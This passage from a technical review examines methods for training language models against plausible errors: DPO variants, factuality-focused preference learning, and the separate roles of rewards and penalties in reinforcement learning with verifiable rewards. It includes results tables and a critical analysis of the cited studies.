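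These results fit the explanation but don't fully prove it. A penalty that limits how far the model can move might stabilise training for other reasons. PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method, was also much less affected by the collapse.

### Leaving out similar pairs

The simplest remedy for DPO is to drop the harmful pairs. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, and refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates fell when they kept more.

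This filter discards at least 85% of the data. Little was lost in this case, because most of the high-scoring pairs consisted of two refusals or two unsafe responses, which teach a model little about when to refuse. But a factual pair whose responses differ only in the final word shows exactly what to correct. Such a pair scores zero, so a filter that keeps the lowest scores would probably remove it. A developer could still use the preferred responses from these pairs for ordinary fine-tuning, which helped in Pang and colleagues' experiment with difficult pairs.

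### Supporting the preferred response

Another remedy keeps every pair and adds an ordinary training term for the preferred response, −α log π(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*), to the DPO loss. In the refusal experiment, this also stopped the rates from falling but raised them less than filtering did.

Cho and colleagues show that the added term's weight, α, is hard to choose. With common settings (α = 1 and β = 0.1), the term pushes up the probability of the preferred response at least ten times as hard as DPO does. DPO's push also fades as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens, while the added term keeps its weight. Training a small model this way for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback drove the probability of the preferred responses towards 100% and moved the model far from its starting point. The near misses remain in the data, but the model learns mostly by imitating the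 good answers.

Their own method, Bounded-DPO, limits how much the loss can gain from suppressing the rejected response. In the loss, it replaces that response's probability with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

With λ = 0.5 and the probabilities from the first table, outcome A has a ratio of 80/7 = 11.4. Outcome B has a ratio of 20/5.5 = 3.6, which is below the starting ratio of 4, so it no longer counts as progress. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, the preferred response keeps at least half of its starting probability as long as each step reduces the loss.

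On a test of following precise instructions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.7 after DPO, 73.5 with the added term and 74.3 with Bounded-DPO. On school mathematics, a much smaller model scored 27.5, 26.9 and 30.0, in the same order. Each result comes from a single run, so the differences may be partly chance. Bounded-DPO keeps near misses in training but gives less reward for pushing their probability towards zero.

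### Changing the penalty or the update

*Gradient-Gated DPO* describes a method that weakens the penalty only after the rejected response has become unlikely. It multiplies the rejected response's part of the loss by a gate

$$g = \sigma\bigl(50\,(s - 0.10)\bigr)$$

where *s* is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The gate is about 0.99 when *s* is 20%, 0.5 at 10% and 0.02 at 2%. A plausible error therefore gets almost the full penalty until training has suppressed it.

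In Pythia-410M, a small model, DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by 11.9, while the gated version raised it by 1.2. The gate also reduced the drop for unrelated responses from 27.6 to 1.4, but the gap between preferred and rejected responses grew by 8.5 instead of 14.5. Ren and Sutherland's remedy of first fine-tuning on both responses didn't help the preferred ones here, and their log-probability fell by 12.2. The evidence that the gate improves the answers themselves is weak because it comes from judge models' comparisons on only 30 prompts.

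The gate may also stay open after training has suppressed a near miss. Suppose 19 of a response's 20 tokens have a probability of 90% and the wrong one has fallen to 0.001%. The geometric mean is still 51%, so the gate stays fully open. A second version of the gate uses the tenth percentile of the token probabilities, which would also fail to detect a single wrong token. Training therefore continues against the near miss, and the gate doesn't protect against the side effects.

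Curvature-aware optimization changes the weight updates. At each step, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* first shifts the output layer's weights slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, then computes the update from the shifted weights. This favours solutions where small changes to the weights affect the loss less. The method adds only 2–3% to training time and discards no pairs. It raised Mistral-7B's Arena-Hard score to 23.1, from 19.0 with DPO.

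The same study tested the method on refusals in Gemma-2B-IT, with and without a filter that removed half of the pairs by CHES score.

| Share of unsafe requests refused | Training requests | Test requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO with curvature-aware updates | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO with filtering | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| DPO with both | 93.2% | 87.7% |

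Filtering worked better than the new updates alone, and combining them worked best. However, this was an easier test than Razin and colleagues' experiment with the same model, because DPO did much less damage. Refusals of training requests fell by 3.5 points here, compared with 26 in theirs. The test-set percentages are consistent with about 65 requests, so DPO and the untrained model differ by a single refusal on that set.

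None of these remedies for DPO separates the wrong part of a near miss from the parts it shares with the right answer. The token-level method for RLVR tries to, but it needs correct attempts at the same problem to identify the shared steps. A DPO pair has only one preferred response for comparison, and if it and the near miss came from different writers, the two may share no steps.

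## Does suppressing popular falsehoods make models more factual?

Plausible errors seem easiest to train against on short factual questions, because the right and wrong answers are often just two names and so share no correct steps that a penalty could damage. The wrong name is often a popular one, such as Vienna for the birthplace of an obscure Austrian composer. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method designed around such errors.

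### How frequent facts crowd out rare ones

Liu and colleagues treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Brand A shoes", "are" and "red". Suppose the training text contains this fact 1,000 times, but contains "Brand B shoes are blue" only once. Ordinary training on the two facts minimises

$$-\xi_1 \log P(o_1 \mid s_1, p) \;-\; \xi_2 \log P(o_2 \mid s_2, p)$$

where *s*, *p* and *o* are the subject, relation and object, and ξ is how often each fact occurs. A model that ignores the brand and gives "red" a probability of 99.9% has an average loss of only 0.008 per sentence, compared with zero for a model that has learned both facts. Training therefore does little to correct the shortcut. According to Liu and colleagues, the model ends up learning which objects usually go with a relation, and gives the popular object for rare subjects too.

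*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) supports this account. It finds that the rate of such errors increases with the logarithm of the popular fact's relative frequency, so each tenfold increase in that frequency adds about the same amount.

### Finding the popular wrong answers

Liu and colleagues find likely answers with beam search, building them token by token and keeping only the 50 most likely partial answers at each step. For the question "What is Yungay the capital of?", the right answer, Yungay Province, ranked 29th, with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³³. They conclude that the model still has some memory of the answer. The ranking is weak evidence of this, because a model could also guess that a town shares its name with its province. If training only suppressed errors, an answer this unlikely, with 28 others ahead of it, would also gain practically nothing.

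The method doesn't penalise those 28 answers directly. It works by category:

1. Run beam search on questions of one type, such as who directed a film, and count which answers the model produces most often.
2. Put the 20 most frequent answers in a pool.
3. For each question, draw five wrong answers at random from the pool and pair each with the right answer.

The pool contains directors the model tends to name in general, so a negative example may be a plausible error for one film and an unlikely answer for another. Some negative examples may be correct, because a film can be both a drama and a comedy and the procedure removes only the recorded answer.

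### What each part of the loss contributes

The loss combines DPO on these pairs with ordinary training on the question and its right answer. Adding ordinary training is a known remedy for likelihood displacement. Liu and colleagues tested each part of the loss separately on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people, works and places, and on questions from Wikidata, a database of facts. In the table, "top 50" is the share of questions whose right answer was among the 50 beam search candidates.

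| Qwen3-4B | PopQA accuracy | PopQA top 50 | Wikidata accuracy | Wikidata top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.05% | 31.60% | 20.65% | 66.96% |
| DPO alone | 9.67% | 18.06% | 33.84% | 47.46% |
| Ordinary training alone | 29.97% | 60.36% | 37.42% | 79.32% |
| Both | 37.69% | 66.39% | 46.20% | 78.98% |

On PopQA, DPO alone made the model worse, even though the preferred response in every pair was the right answer. The right answer also disappeared from many candidate lists, and since the search looks for 50 candidates each time, wrong answers presumably took its place. One would expect this if the model had switched to new wrong answers instead of making fewer errors.

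On Wikidata, the right answer also dropped out of many lists, but accuracy rose. Before training, the right answer ranked first for about 21% of questions, appeared lower on the list for 46% and was absent for 33%. After DPO alone, these shares were about 34%, 14% and 52%.

The number of possible answers may explain the difference. More than six in ten PopQA questions ask for a person's name, and a model that stops naming 20 popular directors can still name thousands of others. Nearly three-quarters of the Wikidata questions ask for an industry, a material, a colour or a shape. With so few alternatives, probability taken from a popular wrong answer is more likely to reach the right one. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

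When the model also trained on the right answers, the negative examples raised accuracy by 7.7 points on PopQA and 8.8 on Wikidata. On Wikidata, the share of right answers in the top 50 barely changed, so the negative examples mainly moved right answers up the list. Results for Qwen3-8B were similar. With Llama3-8B, ordinary training alone lowered PopQA accuracy from 23.7% to 13.4%, while combining it with the negative examples raised accuracy to 50.2%. All the methods used the same training settings, which may not have suited ordinary training on that model.

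The choice of negatives also mattered. When Liu and colleagues drew them from the most popular 10% of answers in the dataset instead of the model's own frequent answers, Qwen3-4B scored only 24.75% on PopQA, below the 29.97% it reached with ordinary training without negatives.

The average probability of the right answer on PopQA could have hidden the failure of DPO alone, because it includes only the questions for which beam search found the right answer. This average can rise just because the harder questions have dropped out. With DPO alone, it rose from 12% to 34%, higher than with any other version.

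### Were the test questions new?

Liu and colleagues trained on about 13,000 PopQA questions, repeated three times, and list 12,518 PopQA questions in their evaluation set. They don't describe a separate test set, so the model had apparently seen the answers to the questions it was tested on. The rise from 13% to 38% therefore measures how many of these facts it memorised. Qwen3-14B's score of 63% fits this reading, since larger models can generally memorise more. Comparing the versions is still informative, but it doesn't show that the model became more accurate about anything else.

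Other abilities changed less. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 71.80 to 66.07 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 83.62 to 80.97 on school mathematics. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, and its score on a harder mathematics test rose from 14.46 to 17.22. Liu and colleagues see no noticeable overall decline, although the loss of almost six points on BBH is hard to dismiss. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the BBH score much further, to 4.02.

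*Training Language Models on Their Most Plausible Errors* argues that training to suppress popular falsehoods should come before a model learns to follow instructions, because its knowledge is easier to change then. The results support this only weakly, since PopQA accuracy rose by 24.6 points for the base model and by 22.5 points for the version that already followed instructions.

### Correcting the preference data

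Popular falsehoods can also enter through the preference data. Asked for the capital of Australia, people may prefer a confident, polished answer naming Sydney to a plain "Canberra", and DPO then trains the model towards the error. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, propose a remedy called F-DPO. They had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, label each response in an existing preference dataset as factual or hallucinated, and then made three changes:

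- If the preferred response was hallucinated and the rejected one was factual, they swapped the two.
- They had a language model rewrite correct answers with two or three subtle errors, which gave them more hallucinated responses.
- They added a margin λ to the loss for pairs with a factual preferred response and a hallucinated rejected one.

For those pairs, the loss becomes

$$L = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(m - \lambda)\bigr)$$

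where *m* is how much the log-probability gap between the two responses has grown since training began. They recommend λ = 100, which is a very large margin. With β = 0.1, a common setting, a pair whose gap has grown by 50 has less than 1% of its maximum weight in ordinary DPO, but more than 99% in F-DPO. Training therefore continues to push against a hallucinated response long after it has become improbable.

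Ordinary DPO lowered the share of Qwen3-8B's responses that counted as hallucinated from 0.424 to 0.302, while F-DPO lowered it to 0.084. Without the label swaps, F-DPO reached 0.150, so the margin reduced the rate more than the corrected labels did. The rate also fell for five of the six other models, but rose from 0.098 to 0.116 for Gemma-2-2B.

GPT-4o-mini also judged these results, giving each answer a factuality score from 0 to 10 without looking anything up. A score below 5 counted as a hallucination. The scores agreed fairly well with human ratings on a sample (a correlation of 0.8). But because the same model had labelled the training data, F-DPO may partly have trained the models to match GPT-4o-mini's labels rather than the facts. The scores also mixed factuality with good conduct. An answer that went along with a request to break an agency's encryption got a 1, and one that refused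 got a 9.

Qwen3-8B was also an unusual starting point, since the older Qwen2-7B began with a hallucination rate of only 0.182 on the same test. Qwen3-8B's helpfulness score rose from 4.76 to 7.07 along with its factuality, so part of the improvement may come from fixing answers that were poor overall. On the AlpacaEval requests, its hallucination rate rose from 0.017 to 0.030 after F-DPO.

The TruthfulQA results are better evidence because they don't depend on a judge. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy at choosing the one true answer among several options rose from 50.0% to 58.5% with F-DPO but fell to 47.2% with ordinary DPO. Fine-tuning on factual answers alone lowered it to 39.3%, so the negative examples seem to have contributed to F-DPO's gain.

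### More true claims and more false ones

A short answer is usually either right or wrong, but a biography can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. FActScore, a common measure, splits a long answer into individual claims, checks each against Wikipedia and reports the share that is correct. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) also reports the number of correct and false claims. Its method used two sets of preference pairs, one for helpfulness and one for factuality. The factuality pairs came from the model's own responses, with the most accurate response preferred over the least accurate.

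| Llama-2 70B, average per biography | Correct claims | False claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on human answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7 |
| Then DPO for helpfulness | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3 |
| Or DPO for factuality only | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1 |
| Full FLAME method | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9 |

DPO for helpfulness made the biographies longer, adding 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 false ones. DPO for factuality removed some of both. The full method's biographies contained more false claims than the fine-tuned model's, but it had the highest score because the number of correct claims grew faster. It produced more correct claims and fewer false ones than DPO for helpfulness, so it did more than change the length. On FAVA, another set of factual questions, it raised correct claims from 21.2 to 29.0 and reduced false ones from 25.8 to 22.2.

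Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained FLAME and found an even higher FActScore of 54.2. But they could not reproduce the claim that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness. A judge preferred its answers to those of ordinary DPO in only 37.7% of comparisons, against 51.2% in the original. They then applied FLAME and four other factuality methods to the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found almost no significant improvement over the unmodified model.

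### Fewer errors by saying less

A model can raise its share of correct claims by leaving out whatever it is unsure of. Some measures partly offset this by also rewarding detail. If an answer makes *T* claims and *S* of them are correct, its precision is *S*/*T*. Its recall is *S*/*K*, capped at one, where *K* is the number of correct claims that counts as enough. The score F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two. The table uses invented answers and *K* = 20.

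| Answer | Correct claims | False claims | Precision | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 20 | 20 | 50% | 0.67 |
| Longer | 30 | 30 | 50% | 0.67 |
| Short | 5 | 1 | 83% | 0.38 |

The short answer scores higher on precision, while the long ones score higher on F1@20. The first two answers score the same on both metrics, although one contains ten more false claims. This difference appears only in the separate counts of true and false claims.

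Refusals can inflate FActScore, because some versions count them as fully correct. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on human-written answers after removing claims that the base model could not consistently recall, then asked it for biographies of 500 people. Compared with fine-tuning on the unedited answers, removing those claims raised FActScore from 34 to 76, but it also raised refusals from 4 to 252 and reduced the number of correct claims from 5,061 to 2,561.

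The reported percentages imply that false claims fell much more than correct ones, from about 9,000 to 2,000, so the model wasn't just making fewer claims overall. In the biographies it did write, it made about 10 correct claims per person both times, while false claims fell from about 18 to 8. Some of that improvement probably comes from refusing to write about more obscure people. These figures don't show whether refusing was the honest response.

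Rewarding detail can also lead a model to add irrelevant facts. In early experiments for *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Reinforcement learning for precision alone, however, led to shorter answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore combined three rewards, for precision, for the number of correct claims and for being better than a reference answer. Precision rose by 23.1 points on average, with 23% more correct claims. Amatya and colleagues did not find both gains when they repeated the training at a tenth of its original length. They also found that excluding irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for the methods that give long answers.

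### Training on what the model already believes

Training on the preferred responses can introduce new errors. In a pilot study, Lin, Gao and colleagues used DPO to train a smaller Llama-2 model to write biographies. The model wrote the preferred responses with access to retrieved documents and the rejected ones without it. The preferred responses were more accurate, but training on these pairs lowered the model's FActScore from 39.1 to 23.5. When the model wrote both responses without documents, and the one with the higher FActScore was preferred, training raised the score from 39.1 to 41.6. Training against the model's own errors didn't help when the preferred responses contained facts the model didn't know.

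*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (July 2025) tests a similar idea without negative examples. Models wrote texts about people, film and book plots, and medical terms, and were then trained on selected claims from them. One training set contained claims that a reference document supported. The other contained claims the model "believed", meaning that a simple classifier predicted they were true from the model's internal activity. The classifier was trained on verified claims about other subjects.

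| Mistral-7B, biographies | Correct claims | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Trained on Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Own text, claims chosen at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Own text, verified claims | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Own text, believed claims | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Training on believed claims worked better than training on verified ones, even though the believed claims contained more errors. The advantage ranged from 0.1 to 7.9 points across three models and three subjects. The study suggests that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to make claims it can't support, and that this does more harm than training on a few familiar errors.

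Random selection achieved about half of the total improvement without checking whether the claims were true, probably in large part because answers became much shorter. An average biography went from roughly 19 correct and 44 false claims to 8 correct and 2 or 3 false ones. The claims that only the classifier accepted were also less detailed than those that only the reference documents supported. Some of the classifier's advantage may therefore come from vaguer claims, which are easier to get right but count the same as detailed ones.

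Becker and colleagues give more direct evidence that training on unfamiliar facts makes models less factual. They kept the questions and the number of refusals the same, and varied the share of claims in the training answers that the base model had already learned. When all the training claims were already learned, 51.8% of the claims in the trained model's biographies were correct, compared with 39.5% when half were and 39.1% when none were. But they also found that training on a model's own unfiltered answers, as in the first stage of FLAME, was no better than training on human-written ones.

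Learning new facts can also damage related knowledge. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model began to make errors about real cities such as Milan after it learned that the invented city "Bergadena" is in Greece. Learning the same about "Loc_fcfb42", which doesn't resemble a city name, had no such effect.

PretrainRL teaches unfamiliar facts of this kind, such as the answer that ranked 29th for Yungay. Its negative examples may help the model learn them, but Liu and colleagues don't report whether the model then makes more errors about similar towns that weren't in the training data.

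## What does penalising confident errors do to reasoning?

Training against popular wrong names did little on its own for facts the model hardly knew. The approach suits mathematics better, because a model that fails a problem on one attempt often solves it on another. Zhu and colleagues trained models separately on RLVR's rewards and its penalties to see what each contributes.

### Rewards only, penalties only

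They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, on 7,500 problems from a dataset called MATH. In one run the model learned only from correct attempts, and in another only from incorrect ones. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem on a fraction *p* of its attempts, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct is $1 - (1-p)^k$. At *p* = 1%, this chance is 1% with one attempt but 92% with 256, so a lower pass@256 means that correct solutions to some problems have become very rare.

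| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 |
| GRPO (both) | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 |
| PPO (both) | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 |
| Penalties with weak rewards | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 |

Training with penalties alone came within a point of the full methods at pass@1, although the model never trained on a correct solution. Training with rewards alone also raised pass@1, but the trained model solved fewer problems than the untrained one with 256 attempts per problem.

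The pattern was similar on AIME 2025, a competition test with 30 problems. Training with rewards alone scored slightly higher at pass@1 (11.6 against 10.0) and lower at pass@256 (43.3 against 53.3). The ten-point gap at pass@256 is only three problems, and a problem counts as solved if any one of 256 attempts is right. Only the final answer is checked, so that attempt could be a lucky guess.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. With penalties alone, entropy stayed close to its starting level. With rewards alone it fell quickly, and with PPO and GRPO it fell more gradually.

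The last row of the table combines penalties with rewards at a tenth of their usual strength. Training on penalties alone made the model noticeably worse after hundreds of steps, and adding these weaker rewards also fixed that.

### Two objectives with the same gradient

Zhu and colleagues conclude that penalties preserve diversity because they return probability to whatever else the model already considered likely. But the objectives themselves can't explain the difference. Let *P* be the total probability of all right attempts at a problem and *W* that of all wrong ones. Since *P* + *W* = 1,

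$$L_{\text{rewards}} = -P, \qquad L_{\text{penalties}} = W = 1 - P$$

$$\nabla L_{\text{penalties}} = -\nabla P = \nabla L_{\text{rewards}}$$

The two losses differ by a constant, so their exact gradients are identical. The weighted combination has the same gradient multiplied by 1.1. If a developer could compute these gradients exactly and follow them in small steps, all three runs would produce the same model.

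In practice, the developer estimates the gradient from a few attempts. Suppose a problem has two right solutions, A at 40% and B at 20%, and one wrong solution at 40%. The table shows how a single sampled attempt changes the logits, for a step of size 1.

| Attempt drawn | Chance | A | B | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only: A | 40% | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Rewards only: B | 20% | −0.4 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
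| Penalties only: wrong solution | 40% | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| Average for either method | | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.24 |

Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, A and B. Rewarding A makes B less likely. The model then draws A more often, so chance differences early in training can nearly eliminate B. Penalising a wrong solution makes both A and B more likely. Even when the model solves the problem every time, rewards keep shifting probability between A and B at random, while penalties stop having any effect. This explains the lower pass@256 after training with rewards without requiring a difference in the average gradient.

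The rewards-only and penalties-only runs also differ in their *baseline*, a number subtracted from every reward. If a right attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the baseline is 0 for rewards-only training and 1 for penalties-only training. GRPO uses the group's average reward as its baseline, and the weighted combination corresponds to a baseline of 0.91. Zhu and colleagues couldn't use the group average in the rewards-only or penalties-only runs, because every attempt in a run had the same reward and subtracting the average would have left zero.

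*Beyond variance reduction* (2020) compares baselines in much simpler settings than language models. Even when a low and a high baseline gave equally noisy gradients, the low one led the model to commit early to actions it had already sampled, while the high one led it to move away from them. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) suggests that this effect may matter more than noise reduction, the usual reason for using a baseline. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) describes several recent RLVR methods that differ from the standard ones mainly in shifting the baseline.

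Repeated updates are another source of difference. Zhu and colleagues made at least four updates from each batch of attempts at 1,024 problems, so the later updates used attempts from a slightly older model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) confirms that a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient when the attempts come from the current model, but can when they don't. The training code reweights each token to correct for the model's changes, but it caps the correction, and the cap works differently for rewards and penalties. For attempts from another model, *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) favours a lower baseline, which weakens the penalties, on the grounds that another model's failures aren't particularly worth learning from.

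Adam, a common optimizer, can add to the difference because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. Two runs with the same average gradient but different noise therefore take steps of different sizes. Zhu and colleagues' loss also averages over the tokens in each attempt, which gives each token in a long attempt less weight, so the equality is no longer exact. They didn't test which of these causes matters most.

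### Weaker models and unfamiliar problems

Zhu and colleagues used only Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the split with three models and got three different results:

- Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with either half, but less than with both. At pass@32, penalties alone only matched the full method.
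- With penalties alone, Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress and eventually wrote garbled characters. With rewards alone, it learned to guess answers without working them out.
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions, got worse with either half and improved only with both.

The researchers attribute the garbled text to penalties that repeatedly move probability away from likely tokens, until irrelevant ones become likely enough to appear. They updated the model about sixteen times on each batch, which may have made this worse.

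In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied both the task and the model. They trained one set of models on mathematics and another on SynLogic, a collection of logic puzzles whose answers a program can check.

| Accuracy | Before training | Both | Penalties only | Rewards only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 40.8 | 71.0 | 68.7 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.5 | 38.6 | 36.9 | 35.7 |
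| Qwen2.5-7B, puzzles | 1.5 | 42.6 | 1.5 | 24.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, puzzles | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 |

Penalties alone produced no improvement on the puzzles, while rewards alone produced more than half of the full improvement. Wu and colleagues conclude that penalties are enough only when a model is already good at the task. The second row doesn't fit this well, because they count Llama on mathematics as a weak combination, yet penalties worked at least as well as rewards there. Penalties may instead fail when the model can't solve the problems at all.

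Sampling noise would explain this. Rewards-only training estimates the gradient from the right attempts, and penalties-only training estimates the same gradient from the wrong ones. If each attempt contributes a gradient of about the same size, the variance of an estimate is proportional to the share of attempts it uses. At 63% accuracy, penalties give the less noisy estimate. At 1.5%, their variance is about 65 times that of rewards, because the model makes many different mistakes and ruling one out gives little information about what is right.

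The weighting of attempts may have contributed too. Wu and colleagues changed nothing else in their standard method, which weights attempts as GRPO does. If they kept those weights, the average penalty on a problem with one right attempt in eight had only a seventh of the effect of the reward.

Their other experiments weaken the evidence from Qwen models in general. When they gave Qwen2.5-7B random rewards, which don't depend on whether an answer is right, its mathematics score still rose from 40.8 to 57.5, more than half of the improvement from correct rewards. Llama's score fell from 32.5 to 26.8.

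Qwen2.5-7B had also apparently seen many of the test problems. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, it completed the rest word for word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for Llama. Wu and colleagues don't think memorisation explains the effect of random rewards, because random rewards also helped Qwen on a type of puzzle it showed no signs of having memorised. But if random rewards can raise a model's score this much, a similar rise after penalties doesn't show that the penalties corrected particular errors.

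### A larger penalty for errors that training has strengthened

GRPO gives every wrong attempt at a problem the same penalty, whether or not the model is confident in it. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, propose a method called ACE that penalises some errors more than others. It compares the current model π with the reference model from before training, and multiplies GRPO's penalty for a wrong attempt *y* by

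$$1 + \alpha \log(1 + e^{c}), \qquad c = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The rewards for right attempts stay the same. With the recommended α = 1, the multiplier works out as follows:

| *c* | Probability compared with the reference model | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 times as high | 3.13 |
| 0 | unchanged | 1.69 |
| −3 | a twentieth | 1.05 |

Xu and colleagues call an error with a positive *c* "overconfident", but *c* measures a change in confidence, not its level. Suppose the reference model gives "salt water" a probability of 70% and training leaves it there. Then *c* is 0 and the multiplier is 1.69. An error that has risen from 1% to 7.4% gets a multiplier of 3.13, although the model is far less likely to make it than to answer "salt water". Since a probability can't exceed one, the multiplier for "salt water" can't exceed 1.89. ACE therefore gives little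 extra penalty to errors the model favoured before training, such as common misconceptions. Those errors still receive more penalties in total, because the model samples them more often.

ACE also can't help when all the attempts at a problem are wrong. None is worse than the group's average, so GRPO gives them no penalty for ACE to multiply. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) describes a method that learns from such groups and sets each wrong attempt's penalty according to the probability the model assigned it. This comes closer to training directly against plausible errors.

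In the experiments, Xu and colleagues divided *c* by the number of tokens in the attempt, which makes the method much less selective than it appears in the table. The multiplier would be 1.74 if training made every token of a wrong solution 10% more likely, and 1.64 if it made every token 10% less likely. The method therefore probably penalised most errors about 70% more than GRPO does, which is similar to how Zhu and colleagues weighted penalties more heavily than rewards.

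| MATH-500 | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 63.0 | 93.5 |
| With GRPO | 73.4 | 91.3 |
| With ACE | 74.2 | 94.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 60.2 | 90.6 |
| With GRPO | 69.4 | 88.6 |
| With ACE | 70.1 | 91.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.1 | 84.8 |
| With GRPO | 52.9 | 79.3 |
| With ACE | 54.1 | 81.5 |

These results are averages over five training runs, which makes them more reliable than most in this field. ACE raised pass@32 by 2.2 to 3.0 points over GRPO, and both Qwen models ended slightly above their starting level. Llama remained 3.3 points below its starting level, so ACE recovered less than half of what Llama had lost under GRPO. Stronger penalties weren't always better. With α = 5, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@1 fell to 72.4, below GRPO's result.

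Xu and colleagues don't report a comparison with a penalty that is 70% larger for every error, which would show whether the selectivity matters. The closest test replaces log(1 + *e*<sup>*c*</sup>) with *c* when *c* is positive and with zero otherwise, which leaves the penalty unchanged for errors that haven't gained probability. This version reached 93.1 at pass@32, so selectivity may account for more than half of the gain over GRPO, although it is hard to see how such small differences between penalties could have so much effect.

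### Does RLVR narrow the range of solutions?

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPS* that penalties on unlikely attempts reduce diversity by causing the squeezing effect, so that RLVR concentrates probability on a few outputs. This seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues.

Their remedy alternates GRPO with short phases in which the model imitates a sample of its own attempts. The sampled attempts are mostly unlikely ones, and they include wrong ones. This resembles Ren and Sutherland's idea of making rejected responses more likely before penalising them. The table totals their pass@128 results on five competition tests, as problems solved out of 150.

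| Problems in the training set | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, untrained | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| With GRPO | 55 | 54 | 56 |
| With SPS | 63 | 68 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, untrained | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| With GRPO | 72 | 76 | 71 |
| With SPS | 75 | 73 | 77 |

GRPO narrowed the range of problems that the small model could solve but widened it considerably for the larger one. Huo and colleagues suggest that this is because the small model's probabilities were more concentrated to begin with. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) finds the opposite pattern. Learning to solve some problems made correct solutions to others less likely, and this happened more in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1.5-billion-parameter one, so model size alone is a poor guide to whether training will narrow the range.

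The direct evidence for squeezing is thin. Huo and colleagues measured the log-probability of the answers the models gave by always choosing the most likely token. On AIME 2024, it rose only from −124.3 to −122.4 with GRPO and stayed at −124.3 with SPS. On AIME 2025, they list the same value to seven decimal places for GRPO, SPS and a third method, probably by mistake. The similarity between a model's attempts fell from 88.3 to 88.2 with GRPO, so by this measure diversity didn't fall.

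Their mathematical argument is also incomplete. It accounts only for the drop in the penalised output's logit, which alone would raise all the other probabilities by the same factor and favour none of them. The squeezing effect also depends on how the training step changes the other logits.

The imitation phase may not have produced the gains either, because it used a learning rate a thousand times smaller than the rest of the training and ran for only four steps per round. The larger model's gains were also inconsistent. In the run with 5,000 problems, its average pass@1 was lower with SPS (5.6) than with GRPO (8.7).

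An experiment by Tang and colleagues suggests that penalties can preserve or reduce diversity, depending on how likely the penalised tokens are. In wrong attempts, stronger penalties on the 20% of tokens with the highest probability raised entropy, while stronger penalties on the 20% with the lowest probability reduced it. This matches the softmax calculation for likely and unlikely errors.

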